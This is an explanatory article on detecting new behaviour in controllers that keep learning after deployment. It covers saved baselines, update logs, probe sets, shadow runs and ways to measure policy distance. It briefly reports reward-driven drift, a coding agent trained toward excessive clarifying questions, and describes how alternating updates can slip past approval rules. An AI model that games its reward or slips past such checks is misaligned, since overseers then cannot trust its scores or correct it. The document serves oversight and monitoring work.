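# Detecting new behaviour in a controller that keeps learning after deployment

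## What changes when a controller learns in use

A controller is the part of a system that turns observations into actions, such as a thermostat or the flight computer that reads an aircraft's sensors and moves its control surfaces. Some controllers learn from data how to make decisions, and some of those keep learning after deployment. The people responsible for such a controller test and approve one version, but a month later a somewhat different version is making the decisions. They have to find out whether those decisions have moved away from the approved ones. If so, the difference may be a new behaviour, meaning a pattern of action that the approved version did not show, or showed too rarely for anyone to record. Someone must then decide whether to accept it or stop it.

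Aviation engineers faced the problem of learning controllers early. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces adaptive control back to at least the 1960s, mostly in research and military systems. At the time of the report, no commercial aircraft carried an adaptive controller. Companies have since put learning controllers into code editors and ride-hailing services, where they make hundreds of millions of decisions.

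### Policies, parameters and learned state

A controller follows a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action or to a probability for each action. The policy is usually written π_θ(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s, where θ is the set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the controller.

Consider a heater whose controller switches it on whenever

w × (20 − T) > c

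where T is the room temperature in degrees Celsius. With w = 1 and c = 1, the heater comes on below 19 degrees. The parameters are w and c, and "on below 19" is the policy they produce. A neural network also turns parameters into a policy, but it has thousands or billions of them, and nobody can read the policy off the numbers as one can here.

A learning rule changes the controller's parameters in response to what has happened, usually by small steps in the direction expected to improve results. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) give the example of a small network with 64 parameters. If the step size shrinks to zero, the network settles on one policy and stops learning; otherwise, there is no final policy.

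A controller's learned state is everything that learning can change, namely its parameters and, in some systems, its stored memories and tools. The baseline is the learned state that the designers approved before deployment, together with the record of how the controller behaved in that state. Runtime learning is any change to the learned state based on experience during deployment.

A controller can change its settings without learning. Many flight controllers look up their parameters by airspeed in a table that engineers filled in before the first flight. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count these as adaptive systems. They define an adaptive system as one whose behaviour changes through an active feedback process, in pursuit of a goal, as its environment changes. The key part of this definition is active feedback, which means that the system measures how well it is performing and refines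 its own parameters accordingly. They call a system fully adaptive if it does this continuously in operation, and partially adaptive if it does so only periodically.

In practice runtime learning takes several forms. An adaptive flight controller may update its parameters on every cycle of its program, and NASA's F-15 programme flew a neural network that learned in the air. Other developers collect live data, train on it, and replace the controller with a new checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters. The code editor Cursor does this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward, the number that training tries to raise. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing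 it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. The developers never write that threshold into the model. They set the reward, and training moves the parameters until the policy roughly respects it. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time, and each round of releasing a checkpoint and gathering data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours.

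Some agents built on language models learn by storing what they gather from feedback, as in *Learning on the Job* (2026), so their learned state changes even though their parameters stay frozen.

### Three changes that look alike from outside

Suppose the owner notices that the heater now runs day and night. Three explanations are possible, and the electricity bill may be the same in each case. First, somebody may have moved the heater to an unheated garage, where the thermometer reads 5 degrees, a temperature that nobody tried in testing. The policy is unchanged but receives new inputs. Second, somebody may have left a window open, so that an hour of heating no longer warms the room as it did. The policy is again unchanged, but the world responds differently to its actions. Third, learning may have moved c from 1 to −5, so that the controller now switches the heater on at any reading below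 25 degrees. Only this third case is runtime learning, because the policy itself has changed.

Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum that a controller must swing upright by applying torque at a joint, and they made the joint rust so that friction grew over 250,000 steps. One controller kept learning throughout. Every 30,000 steps, the experimenters copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning. On a pendulum without rust, the later copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as friction rose, because a policy learned at low friction had not learned to apply the larger torques that a stiff joint needs. Someone watching only the pendulum would have seen the controller's behaviour deteriorate, even though its parameters had not changed.

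Unlike the other two, runtime learning can change how the controller responds to the same observation. A fixed policy given the same observation as last month, and the same short-term memory if it keeps any, will return the same action probabilities, but a policy that has learned since then may return different ones. This makes a stored copy of the baseline valuable, because without it there is nothing to compare the current policy with.

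The causes also interact. When a ride-hailing controller sends a driver across town, it changes where drivers are, and so changes its own future inputs. If it is also learning, the new inputs change its parameters, which changes its later assignments. An investigator may then find all three kinds of change at once, each partly caused by the others.

### Three levels at which a change can show

An observer can look for change in the controller's parameters, in its decisions, or in the behaviour of the whole system (the controller and whatever it controls). A change at one level may not appear at another.

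If learning doubles both of the heater controller's parameters, to w = 2 and c = 2, the heater still comes on below 19 degrees and no decision changes. If instead w stays at 1 and c rises to 1.2, the heater comes on below 18.8, so decisions differ for readings between 18.8 and 19. In most rooms nobody would notice, because the temperature passes through that band in a few minutes. But in a room that settles at 18.9 degrees without heating, the baseline heater would switch on all winter and the new one never would. In the open window example, by contrast, the system behaves differently even though its parameters and policy stay the same.

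The same disconnection occurs on a large scale in real networks. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents learning to play Atari games. These agents score every available action and take the one with the highest score. The researchers compared each network with its copy from one update earlier and found that, in a typical run, the top-scoring action had changed in about 10 percent of situations. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000.

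Late in training, after the agents' performance had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of situations. Schaul and colleagues found that most of these switches were between buttons that do different things. A training method that widened the gap between the best and second-best scores reduced the switching, which suggests that many switches happen where two actions score nearly alike.

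These agents were still in training, on games, and a deployed controller with smaller or rarer updates may be much steadier. But the finding matters for any monitoring scheme. In those late runs, an alarm triggered by every changed decision would have sounded constantly, although performance was not changing. Monitoring only the game score would have missed a large and continuing change of policy.

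Learning from one situation can also change how a controller behaves in others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses how training a network on one batch of situations alters its outputs for situations outside the batch. A controller that learns from today's weather may therefore decide differently in weather it has not met for months, and nobody will see the difference until that weather returns.

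### Why testing before release does not cover the learned controller

Wilkinson and colleagues write that safety assurance in aviation rests on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Runtime learning undermines their ability to do all three.

No programme of tests can show that the controller meets its requirements at every parameter value it might learn, because the parameters are real-valued and can take infinitely many values even within a permitted range. Even a coarse division into ten bands per parameter leaves 10^20 combinations for twenty parameters. Conventional testing copes with large input ranges by grouping inputs that the software treats alike and trying a few from each group. The FAA report called for a similar technique for learned states and said that none was known.

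Prediction also fails because an engineer needs to know the right output to judge a test. For a controller that has been learning, the right output depends on a learned state that has changed in service and that the engineer may be unable to observe. According to the report, engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history. Two copies of the same approved controller, installed in aircraft that fly different routes, may behave differently after a year.

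The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A developer may retrain a learned system on data from service, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The roadmap considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning system, so assurance has to address the learning process itself, and it treats this as a matter for research. European rules are changing but may not yet cover learning systems. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in June 2026. Its proposed rules of November 2025 leave out systems that learn online, according to 120magl's *Future Trends in UAS Technology*, an article on drones.

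Frequent checkpoints don't fit neatly into either of the FAA's two classes. Cursor releases a new version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company runs each checkpoint through a set of evaluations before release to catch significant regressions. Cursor can do this because each version is static while it serves users, whereas a controller that updates on every cycle leaves no time to test each version before it is used.

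### The case for letting it learn

Behdin and colleagues argue that switching off learning at release is a mistake for many deployed systems, even though it is a simple way to avoid the trouble learning causes. Much of the best-known work in reinforcement learning did switch it off, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Their argument applies to a controller that still receives a trustworthy signal of how well it is doing, in a world too complex for any policy it could practically reach to be the best everywhere. They reason that any policy such a controller settles on will leave some avoidable shortfall, and that the best controller never settles on one. The world also keeps changing. The controller's own actions alter it, as with the ride-hailing drivers; machinery wears and seasons change; the people in charge revise their goals; and situations arise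 that no training phase contained. They accept that a fixed policy is enough for some problems, such as checkers, which a program has solved.

They offer the rusting pendulum and two commercial cases as evidence. Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, which learns from each day's matches, brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. This shows that learning in deployment can be useful. It is weaker evidence that learning must be continuous, because the Tab figures compare a new model with an old one and don't show how well ordinary retraining on the same data would have done.

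Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy carries risks even if engineers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures, because the environment changes and the policy then either degrades or needs people to intervene. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a fixed policy is free of risk, but it does not establish that a learning controller is safer. They themselves advise practitioners to monitor continually and keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also object to routine retraining because each update has to wait for human judgement, but that wait is a safeguard where a bad update could hurt someone. In the pendulum example, however, the frozen controller is the one that fails when friction is rising, so a monitor that treats every departure from the baseline as a fault would flag the controller that is coping as faulty.

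### Adaptation and drift

Monitoring therefore has to distinguish two kinds of learned change, adaptation and drift. Adaptation, such as the larger torques on the rusting pendulum, serves the controller's declared purpose within limits its designers accepted. Drift is change that the designers did not intend and that does not serve the declared purpose.

Composer's behaviour drifted because of how its reward was designed. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made to a user's code, and an answer that asked a clarifying question contained no edit to penalise. Training therefore pushed the model towards asking questions whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen steeply if they had not caught the trend through monitoring and changed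 the reward. The learning rule worked correctly throughout and the model was doing well by its reward, so a rising reward is not enough to distinguish adaptation from drift.

The wider literature also uses "drift" in other senses. EASA (2026) lists "data drift", which refers to the data reaching the system, among the things operators must detect after deployment. Statisticians use "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Both terms describe an environment change, which is a change in the inputs or in how the world responds to actions, and both kinds of drift can happen to a controller that has learned nothing since release.

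Control engineers also use "drift" in the term "parameter drift", which means that parameters wander because the data do not determine their values. In the heater, only the ratio of c to w affects decisions, so the controller cannot learn from experience whether w = 1, c = 1 or w = 2, c = 2, and noise can move the pair a long way without any visible change in behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues include preventing this among the safety objectives for an adaptive flight controller. The danger is greatest in calm, steady flight, when the commands and the aircraft's responses vary too little for the learning rule to distinguish good parameter values from bad ones. One remedy they list is to let the controller learn only when the signals carry enough information.

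## Fixing the baseline and recording what is learned

Learning overwrites the controller's original parameters. To compare the updated controller with the approved one, engineers have to save a runnable copy of the approved controller before release, along with a record of how it behaved.

### What to save before release

Reproducing a controller requires more than its parameters. Many controllers rescale each sensor reading using running averages of earlier readings, and if those averages keep changing, the same parameters will produce different decisions. *GzDRL* (2026), a study of robot learning in simulation, restored and froze this rescaling before each test of a saved policy.

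The record should also include the exploration settings. A learning controller often tries an action other than the one it rates best, to collect data on the result. If the heater makes a random choice 1 percent of the time and someone raises that to 5 percent, it will make more odd decisions without having learned anything.

The optimiser is the part of the learning rule that turns errors into parameter changes, and it usually keeps running averages of recent changes. Two controllers with identical parameters but different averages will learn different things from the same data. Without the saved optimiser state, which includes these averages, nobody can restart learning from the approved point and see whether it proceeds the same way.

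An agent built on a language model has more parts that can change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into the model, its prompts, its persistent memory, its tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the constraints on what it may do. The baseline has to include all of these as they stood at release, along with the contents of memory.

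Software and hardware can change a controller's behaviour because they affect how numbers are rounded, and a small rounding difference can decide between two actions with nearly equal scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that a language model continues with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. New drivers or libraries can have this effect even when the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) stays fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs differed in tests of 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests processed together), even though the model always chose its top-scoring word. A baseline record should therefore include these settings and the numerical precision. When a company moves to new servers, its engineers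 can run the saved baseline on the old and new servers and count the differences caused by the move alone.

The behavioural record should cover the full range of conditions the controller is designed for, including rare and dangerous ones. It should include the probability of each action as well as the action chosen, because an action whose probability falls from 90 to 60 percent is still the preferred one. It should also include the conditions of each test. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a cheap robot arm that puts a ball in a basket, five saved policies started moving in 16 of 50 trials in bright light but only 2 of 50 in dim light. Without a record of the lighting, an engineer could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of learning. The researchers also kept full recordings, which contradicted the operator's score sheet in 27 of 1,340 trials.

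### How much the baseline varies by itself

A saved controller may score differently each time it takes the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of several coding agents ten times on the same 500 software repairs. The share of repairs an agent completed differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. One agent ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent with its sampling temperature at zero, a setting that should remove randomness from its choice of words. Someone who tested that agent before release and again a month later could have found a five-point improvement even though the agent had learned nothing.

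The remedy is to run the baseline many times before release and note the spread. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, give a formula for how many runs a comparison needs. They separate σ, the standard deviation when the same saved agent repeats a test, from τ, the standard deviation in true quality between agents that separate learning runs produce. Only σ matters when comparing two saved states. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of Δ, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each state needs at least

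N = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × σ²

runs. With σ at 1.5 points, which is typical of the coding agents, detecting a change of two points takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a change of one point takes 36. A difference too small to stand out from this variation is no evidence of learning, though it doesn't prove that nothing changed.

Physical tests are harder to repeat many times. The robot-arm study had 40 trials per condition, too few to detect differences smaller than about 25 points.

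The other kind of variation, τ, comes from learning itself. Seeds can affect a controller's starting parameters, the order of its training data and its exploration. In the *GzDRL* experiments, five training runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. Two policies for the robot arm were trained by the same recipe on the same 100 demonstrations, yet one failed all 20 of its trials and the other succeeded in 6 of 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap.

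Engineers can measure how much chance affects what a deployed controller learns by starting several copies from the saved baseline and training each on the same data with a different seed. If the resulting copies differ widely, chance had a large part in what the deployed controller learned. The controller has still learned, and its new behaviour affects people just as much, so seed variation shouldn't justify ignoring a change that repeated tests have confirmed.

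Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained under identical conditions can earn similar rewards while acting differently, and that these differences affect how they fail. The baseline should therefore include the variation in actions as well as in scores.

### Probe sets and shadow runs

One way engineers can use the saved baseline after release is to test it and a frozen copy of the current policy on a probe set, which is a fixed collection of situations. Because both receive the same inputs, a change in the weather or the customers cannot explain a difference in their behaviour. A probe set can also include emergencies that may not occur in service for years.

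A probe set contains only the readings somebody thought to include. For the heater whose threshold slipped from 19 degrees to 18.8, a probe set of whole-degree readings will miss the change, while one with a reading every tenth of a degree will catch it at 18.8 and 18.9. A probe set can also become outdated. If the owner moves the heater to a garage at 5 degrees, probe readings from 15 to 25 no longer cover the conditions in which it works.

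*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, recommends testing each update on a persistent set and on a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. This is a good reason to keep a runnable copy of the baseline controller, not just its old answers, so that engineers can test it in situations they add later. They should report results for the old and new situations separately, or a change in the probe set may look like a change in the controller.

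Probes must also test the parts of the system that may change. *RADE* measures the share of requests for which two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or escalating to a person. According to the framework's own description, this misses a changed answer of the same type. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a robot whose planner stayed frozen while its skills changed. Probes of the planner found no drift, as the design guaranteed, yet the robot's actions varied more than under any other method compared. The experimenters also unfroze the planner to check that their probe could register a change, and it did. Any team can run the same check before trusting a probe that detects no change.

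In a shadow run, the baseline receives live inputs alongside the current controller but does not act. Developers more often run a new policy in shadow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a new policy that logs what it would have done while the existing controller stays in charge. Live inputs reveal things that prepared tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with candidate upgrades in which shadow runs found an average of 17 cases of policy drift that isolated testing had missed, partly because timing differs in live use.

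A shadow run tests the baseline under current conditions, but the baseline's choices don't affect the readings it receives next. Take the heater that learned to come on below 25 degrees, in a room that now stays close to 25. If the baseline had been in charge, it would have let the room cool to 19 degrees and then started heating. In the shadow run, the room never gets that cold, so the baseline leaves the heater off at every reading, and adding up those decisions wrongly suggests that it would have used no electricity. The shadow run correctly shows that the two policies disagree near 25 degrees, but it can't show what would have happened under the baseline's control.

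The problem gets worse with longer chains of actions. If a shadow agent proposes a database query that nobody runs, it has no result to base its next step on. Hussing and colleagues avoid this in simulation by comparing policies over the states those policies reach. Engineers with a good simulator can do the same with the baseline, but any errors in the simulator will then affect the comparison.

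### Fixed and rolling references

An engineer must also decide which earlier version to compare with. A fixed reference stays the same until somebody deliberately replaces it, while a rolling reference is always the version just before the one being checked. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring data streams, describes both kinds. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which applies them to online retail and other data, notes that a fixed reference takes substantially less computing.

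Suppose that each week learning changes the controller's decisions in a different 0.5 percent of the probe situations, and that no decision changes back. The alarm sounds when the difference from the baseline exceeds 2 percent.

| End of week | Difference from the previous week | Difference from the saved baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
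| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% (alarm) |

The week-to-week comparison never triggers the alarm, even though the controller makes different decisions in 26 percent of the situations after a year. With a lower limit of 0.4 percent, the comparison would detect the change, but it would also cause false alarms if repeated tests of an unchanged controller differ by 1 percent.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this kind of decline in diagnostic software. One approval rule allowed an update to score up to 5 points lower than the last approved version on either of two accuracy measures, provided that the other improved. The simulated manufacturer submitted updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure fell. Every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25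 points, and the final version was significantly worse than the first on both. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials.

A fixed reference has a different weakness, because a version that has lost most of its recent gains may still beat the original and be approved. When the simulated updates first improved and then alternately worsened and recovered, the rule that compared them only with the original version did worst. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version controlled the decline in both simulations, although it was slower to approve large improvements.

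Lonkar proposes requiring each update to improve on the current version in at least one main objective, and using a fixed reference to protect abilities that the agent must not lose. Developers who want to replace the fixed reference must first compare the new one with the old in a "bridge test", which makes the total permitted loss explicit. For example, three replacements that may each lose 1 point, followed by an update that may lose 2, allow a total loss of 5 points from the original. This bound holds only if the measure and the test conditions stay the same throughout. The tests also need many samples. In Lonkar's simulation, even with 5,000 samples for each measurement, the method accepted only about half of the good updates when the scoring was unbiased. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

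Neither reference helps if the measure is too narrow. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of updates can keep raising a score measured under a time limit while the number of tasks the agent can eventually solve falls. An agent might start by solving four tasks quickly and six slowly, then five quickly and three slowly, and then six quickly and none slowly. Its timed score rises from 4 to 6 while the total number of tasks it can solve falls from 10 to 6. A comparison with the original would still show an improvement, because it uses the same time limit. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

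Rolling comparisons remain useful for locating a sudden change. They need care with controllers like the game-playing agents that Schaul and colleagues studied, whose preferred actions kept switching after their scores had levelled off. Neighbouring versions of such a controller may differ greatly every time, even if it is only switching between equally good actions. Comparing each version with the fixed baseline as well helps to distinguish this switching from steady movement away from the baseline.

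### What to log at each update

A comparison can establish that the controller changed between March and April, but an investigator will want to know which update did it. Each update therefore needs a log entry. For the heater, one might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 02:10 |
| Trigger | Nightly schedule |
| Data used | 96 readings from 2 March, thermometer B |
| Update size | c from 1.0 to 1.2; w unchanged |
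| Probe decisions changed | 2 of 200 |
| State before and after | Fingerprints of both saved files |

If the owner later complains that a room at 18.9 degrees stays cold, an investigator can search for the update that changed the decision at that reading, find this entry and check whether thermometer B was faulty. The entry records how many probe decisions changed because the size of a parameter change doesn't reliably show how much it affects behaviour. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents. If the hash after one update doesn't match the hash before the next, something other than the logged learning has altered the controller. The entry should also record the version of the reward and the learning settings in force, since people change those too.

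Together these entries form the learning history that Wilkinson and colleagues said engineers need. Keeping them is easy for a controller that changes every few hours. A controller that updates 50 times a second makes 4.3 million updates a day. If it has 20 parameters of 8 bytes each, saving them all takes about 0.7 gigabytes a day, which is manageable, but saving a network of a billion parameters at every step is not feasible. Engineers can instead save the network's full state at intervals, keep the data and random seeds from in between, and rerun the learning to inspect a particular moment. The rerun will match the original only if the software and arithmetic are also the same.

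### Versioning an agent's runtime state

Language-model agents make this record harder to keep, because their memory and tools may change during ordinary work, without anyone releasing an update. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers treat an agent's runtime state as versioned architecture, with the same discipline they apply to software design. Providers would take numbered snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, and monitor its behaviour against the assessed baseline.

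Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run anyway. Unless a provider can restore the state behind an odd decision and replay it, nobody can tell whether the decision was ordinary variation or the result of something the agent had stored. The distinction also matters legally in the European Union, where a substantial change may require a new assessment. Their proposal comes from legal analysis and they did not test it on a working agent, but repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues show how large the ordinary variation can be.

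Restoring an agent's earlier state requires more than its old prompt. Lonkar's list for a recovery package includes the versions of tools and their interfaces, the request routing, and whatever current software needs to read old memory. Outside services may have changed their answers since the snapshot was taken, so a faithful replay also needs a log of what each tool returned. Memory snapshots may contain personal data, and Nannini and colleagues note that Spain's data protection authority wants agent memory to have strict retention periods and to allow erasure. A provider may therefore have to delete some of the evidence of why its agent changed.

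## Measuring how far decisions have moved

An engineer who can run the baseline and the current policy on the same situations still has to measure how far apart they are. The engineer can compare the policies' parameters, the signals inside their networks, the probabilities of their actions, or the paths that the machine follows under each. Comparing parameters requires two saved files and very little computing, while comparing paths means running the system or a simulator many times. But harm comes from what the machine does, so the measures that need less computing are useful only as far as they predict its behaviour.

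### Distance between parameters

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the parameters:

‖θ_new − θ_old‖ = √ Σᵢ (θ_new,i − θ_old,i)²

Consider a very small neural network that decides when a warehouse vehicle brakes. It takes one reading, x, which rises as an obstacle gets nearer, and passes it to two hidden units, the intermediate calculations between input and output. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network then combines the two results:

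score = 1 × ReLU(3x) + 2 × ReLU(2x)

The vehicle brakes when the score reaches 7. At x = 1 the score is 3 + 4 = 7, so it brakes.

Now suppose the two hidden units swap places, giving 2 × ReLU(2x) + 1 × ReLU(3x). All four parameters have changed by 1, so the distance is 2, yet the score is the same for every reading. Suppose instead that learning lowers the 3 to 2.99. The distance is 0.01, which is 200 times smaller, but at x = 1 the score is now 6.99 and the vehicle doesn't brake.

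Larger networks have far more of these equivalent arrangements. A layer of d units has d! orderings that compute the same thing, so a layer of ten units has 3.6 million. *Model Merging* (2026) multiplies these counts across layers to get the number of arrangements of a whole network. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes another equivalence in ReLU networks, where multiplying the weight into a unit by ten and dividing the weight out of it by ten leaves the output unchanged.

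*A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) tested the effect on a network with 512 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. The experimenters trained it repeatedly from the same starting weights, rearranged by 0 to 511 swaps, and found that the distance between the trained networks rose with the number of swaps. They recommend matching the units of the two networks first, then reporting the remaining distance and the number of swaps. Matching matters most when someone retrains a controller from scratch. A controller that learns in small steps from its saved baseline is unlikely to swap two units, though parameter drift can still add to the distance.

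Parameter distance is somewhat informative about behaviour. *Perspective* (2017) compared different solutions that the same network can reach in training and found that the distance between them correlated with how differently they misclassified inputs. A small change in parameters also limits how much the output can move. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) gives an upper bound, which is the sum over all layers of the size of the weight change, times the size of the signal entering the layer, times the most that later layers can magnify a signal. In the braking network this gives 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.03, against a true change of 0.01. The bound loosens quickly with depth, because ten later layers that can each double a signal contribute a factor of 1,024. It also applies to the score and not to the action, so it can't rule out a change of action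 when the score is right at the threshold.

### Weighting parameters by their effect

A better measure counts a parameter's change more heavily if the parameter has more influence on the controller's decisions. Fisher information provides such weights. For parameter i it is

Fᵢᵢ = average of (∂ log π_θ(a | s) / ∂θᵢ)²

where the average runs over situations s and over the actions a that the baseline would choose in them. A parameter that barely affects any action's probability has a value near zero. The full Fisher matrix F also has an entry for each pair of parameters, because two changes may cancel or reinforce each other. Writing Δ for the list of parameter changes, the weighted distance is

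½ Σᵢⱼ Δᵢ Fᵢⱼ Δⱼ

For small changes, this approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much action probabilities differ. The late-braking example below shows the full calculation. The divergence grows with the square of the parameter change, so a change half as large produces about a quarter of the divergence. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) uses this relation in its proofs.

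The Fisher matrix of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries and takes up about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each, whereas its diagonal takes up 4 megabytes. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) calls the exact matrix intractable for modern networks and keeps only the diagonal, which it estimates from a random batch of data. This discards much of the information in the full matrix. On a scale where 1 means that two matrices are proportional, *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) found an overlap of about 0.09 between the diagonal and the full matrix. Euclidean distance, which weights every parameter equally, scored about 0.01.

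An engineer computing this distance needs a sample of situations and the baseline's gradients in each, and the result covers only the sampled situations. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that published methods approximate the averages over situations and actions in different ways, so the baseline record should state which method the engineers used. The formula also applies only near the baseline. For example, it can give a large distance when two hidden units swap places, even though the swap doesn't change the controller's decisions.

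### Distance between activations

Another approach is to compare the outputs of the hidden units, called activations, while both networks process the same inputs. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a simple and widely used way to do it. In its basic form, let X hold the baseline's activations, with a row for each situation and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the current network's. After shifting every column to an average of zero,

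CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the two sets of activations match up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Reordering the columns doesn't affect it, so it correctly ignores a swap of two units.

CKA also fails to detect changes outside the top ten principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most across inputs, according to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). A signal that matters only in rare emergencies varies little in ordinary data, so CKA could easily miss its loss. CKA can also give false alarms. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes researchers who altered several layers to produce CKA scores of their choosing while barely changing the networks' outputs.

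Activations can give early warning of new behaviour. In the 2021 tests, differences in activations on familiar inputs sometimes predicted how networks would perform on unfamiliar ones, although on one difficult set of networks no measure did significantly better than chance. Engineers should therefore test more situations when activations shift, and keep checking the controller's actions even when they find no shift.

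### Distance between action probabilities

Total variation distance compares what the two policies would do in one situation s:

TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)|

The measure runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the policies never choose the same action. For controllers that always take their top-scoring action, it is 0 or 1 in each situation, and its average is the share of situations in which the action has changed. Schaul and colleagues measured essentially this share and found that a single update changed about 10 percent of a game-playing agent's choices.

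Suppose that at baseline the warehouse vehicle brakes late in 2 percent of its approaches to a crossing, and that after some weeks of learning it brakes late in 6 percent. If the vehicle always brakes either late or on time, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04.

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one compares the same probabilities by their ratio:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σₐ π_new(a) × ln(π_new(a) / π_old(a))

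Late braking is three times as likely as before and now happens in 6 percent of approaches, so it contributes 0.06 × ln 3 = 0.06 × 1.0986 = 0.0659. Timely braking has become slightly less likely, so it contributes 0.94 × ln(0.94 / 0.98) = 0.94 × (−0.0417) = −0.0392. The sum is about 0.0267 nats per approach. A nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural.

The number measures how quickly evidence builds up that the new policy, rather than the old one, is producing the observed behaviour. Over 100 independent approaches it adds up to 2.67 nats, so the record will typically be about 14 times as probable under the new policy as under the old one (e^2.67 ≈ 14). An engineer can estimate the number from a log that records the probability each policy gave to each action taken, by dividing the new policy's probability by the old one's and averaging the logarithm of that ratio.

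KL divergence depends on direction. The divergence of old from new is 0.0189 nats. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions because it compares each policy with the average of the two, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The following table compares three changes in the rate of late braking that have the same total variation.

| Late braking, old to new | Total variation | KL, new from old | KL, old from new | Jensen-Shannon |
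|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% to 52% | 0.04 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.0008 |
| 2% to 6% | 0.04 | 0.0267 | 0.0189 | 0.0054 |
| 0% to 4% | 0.04 | infinite | 0.0408 | 0.0141 |

Total variation does not distinguish between a common action becoming slightly more common and a rare one tripling in probability. KL divergence gives much more weight to the rare action, and is infinite if the controller now takes an action that the baseline never would. This is useful for finding new behaviour but awkward when the probabilities are estimated from counts, because the value is also infinite if the baseline could have taken the action but happened not to during its tests. Engineers usually avoid this by assigning unseen actions a small probability, but the result then depends on the probability they choose.

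By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL / 2). *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses this inequality in comparing ways to train language models. For the vehicle, the bound is 0.116, nearly three times the true value, so it is better to calculate total variation directly where possible.

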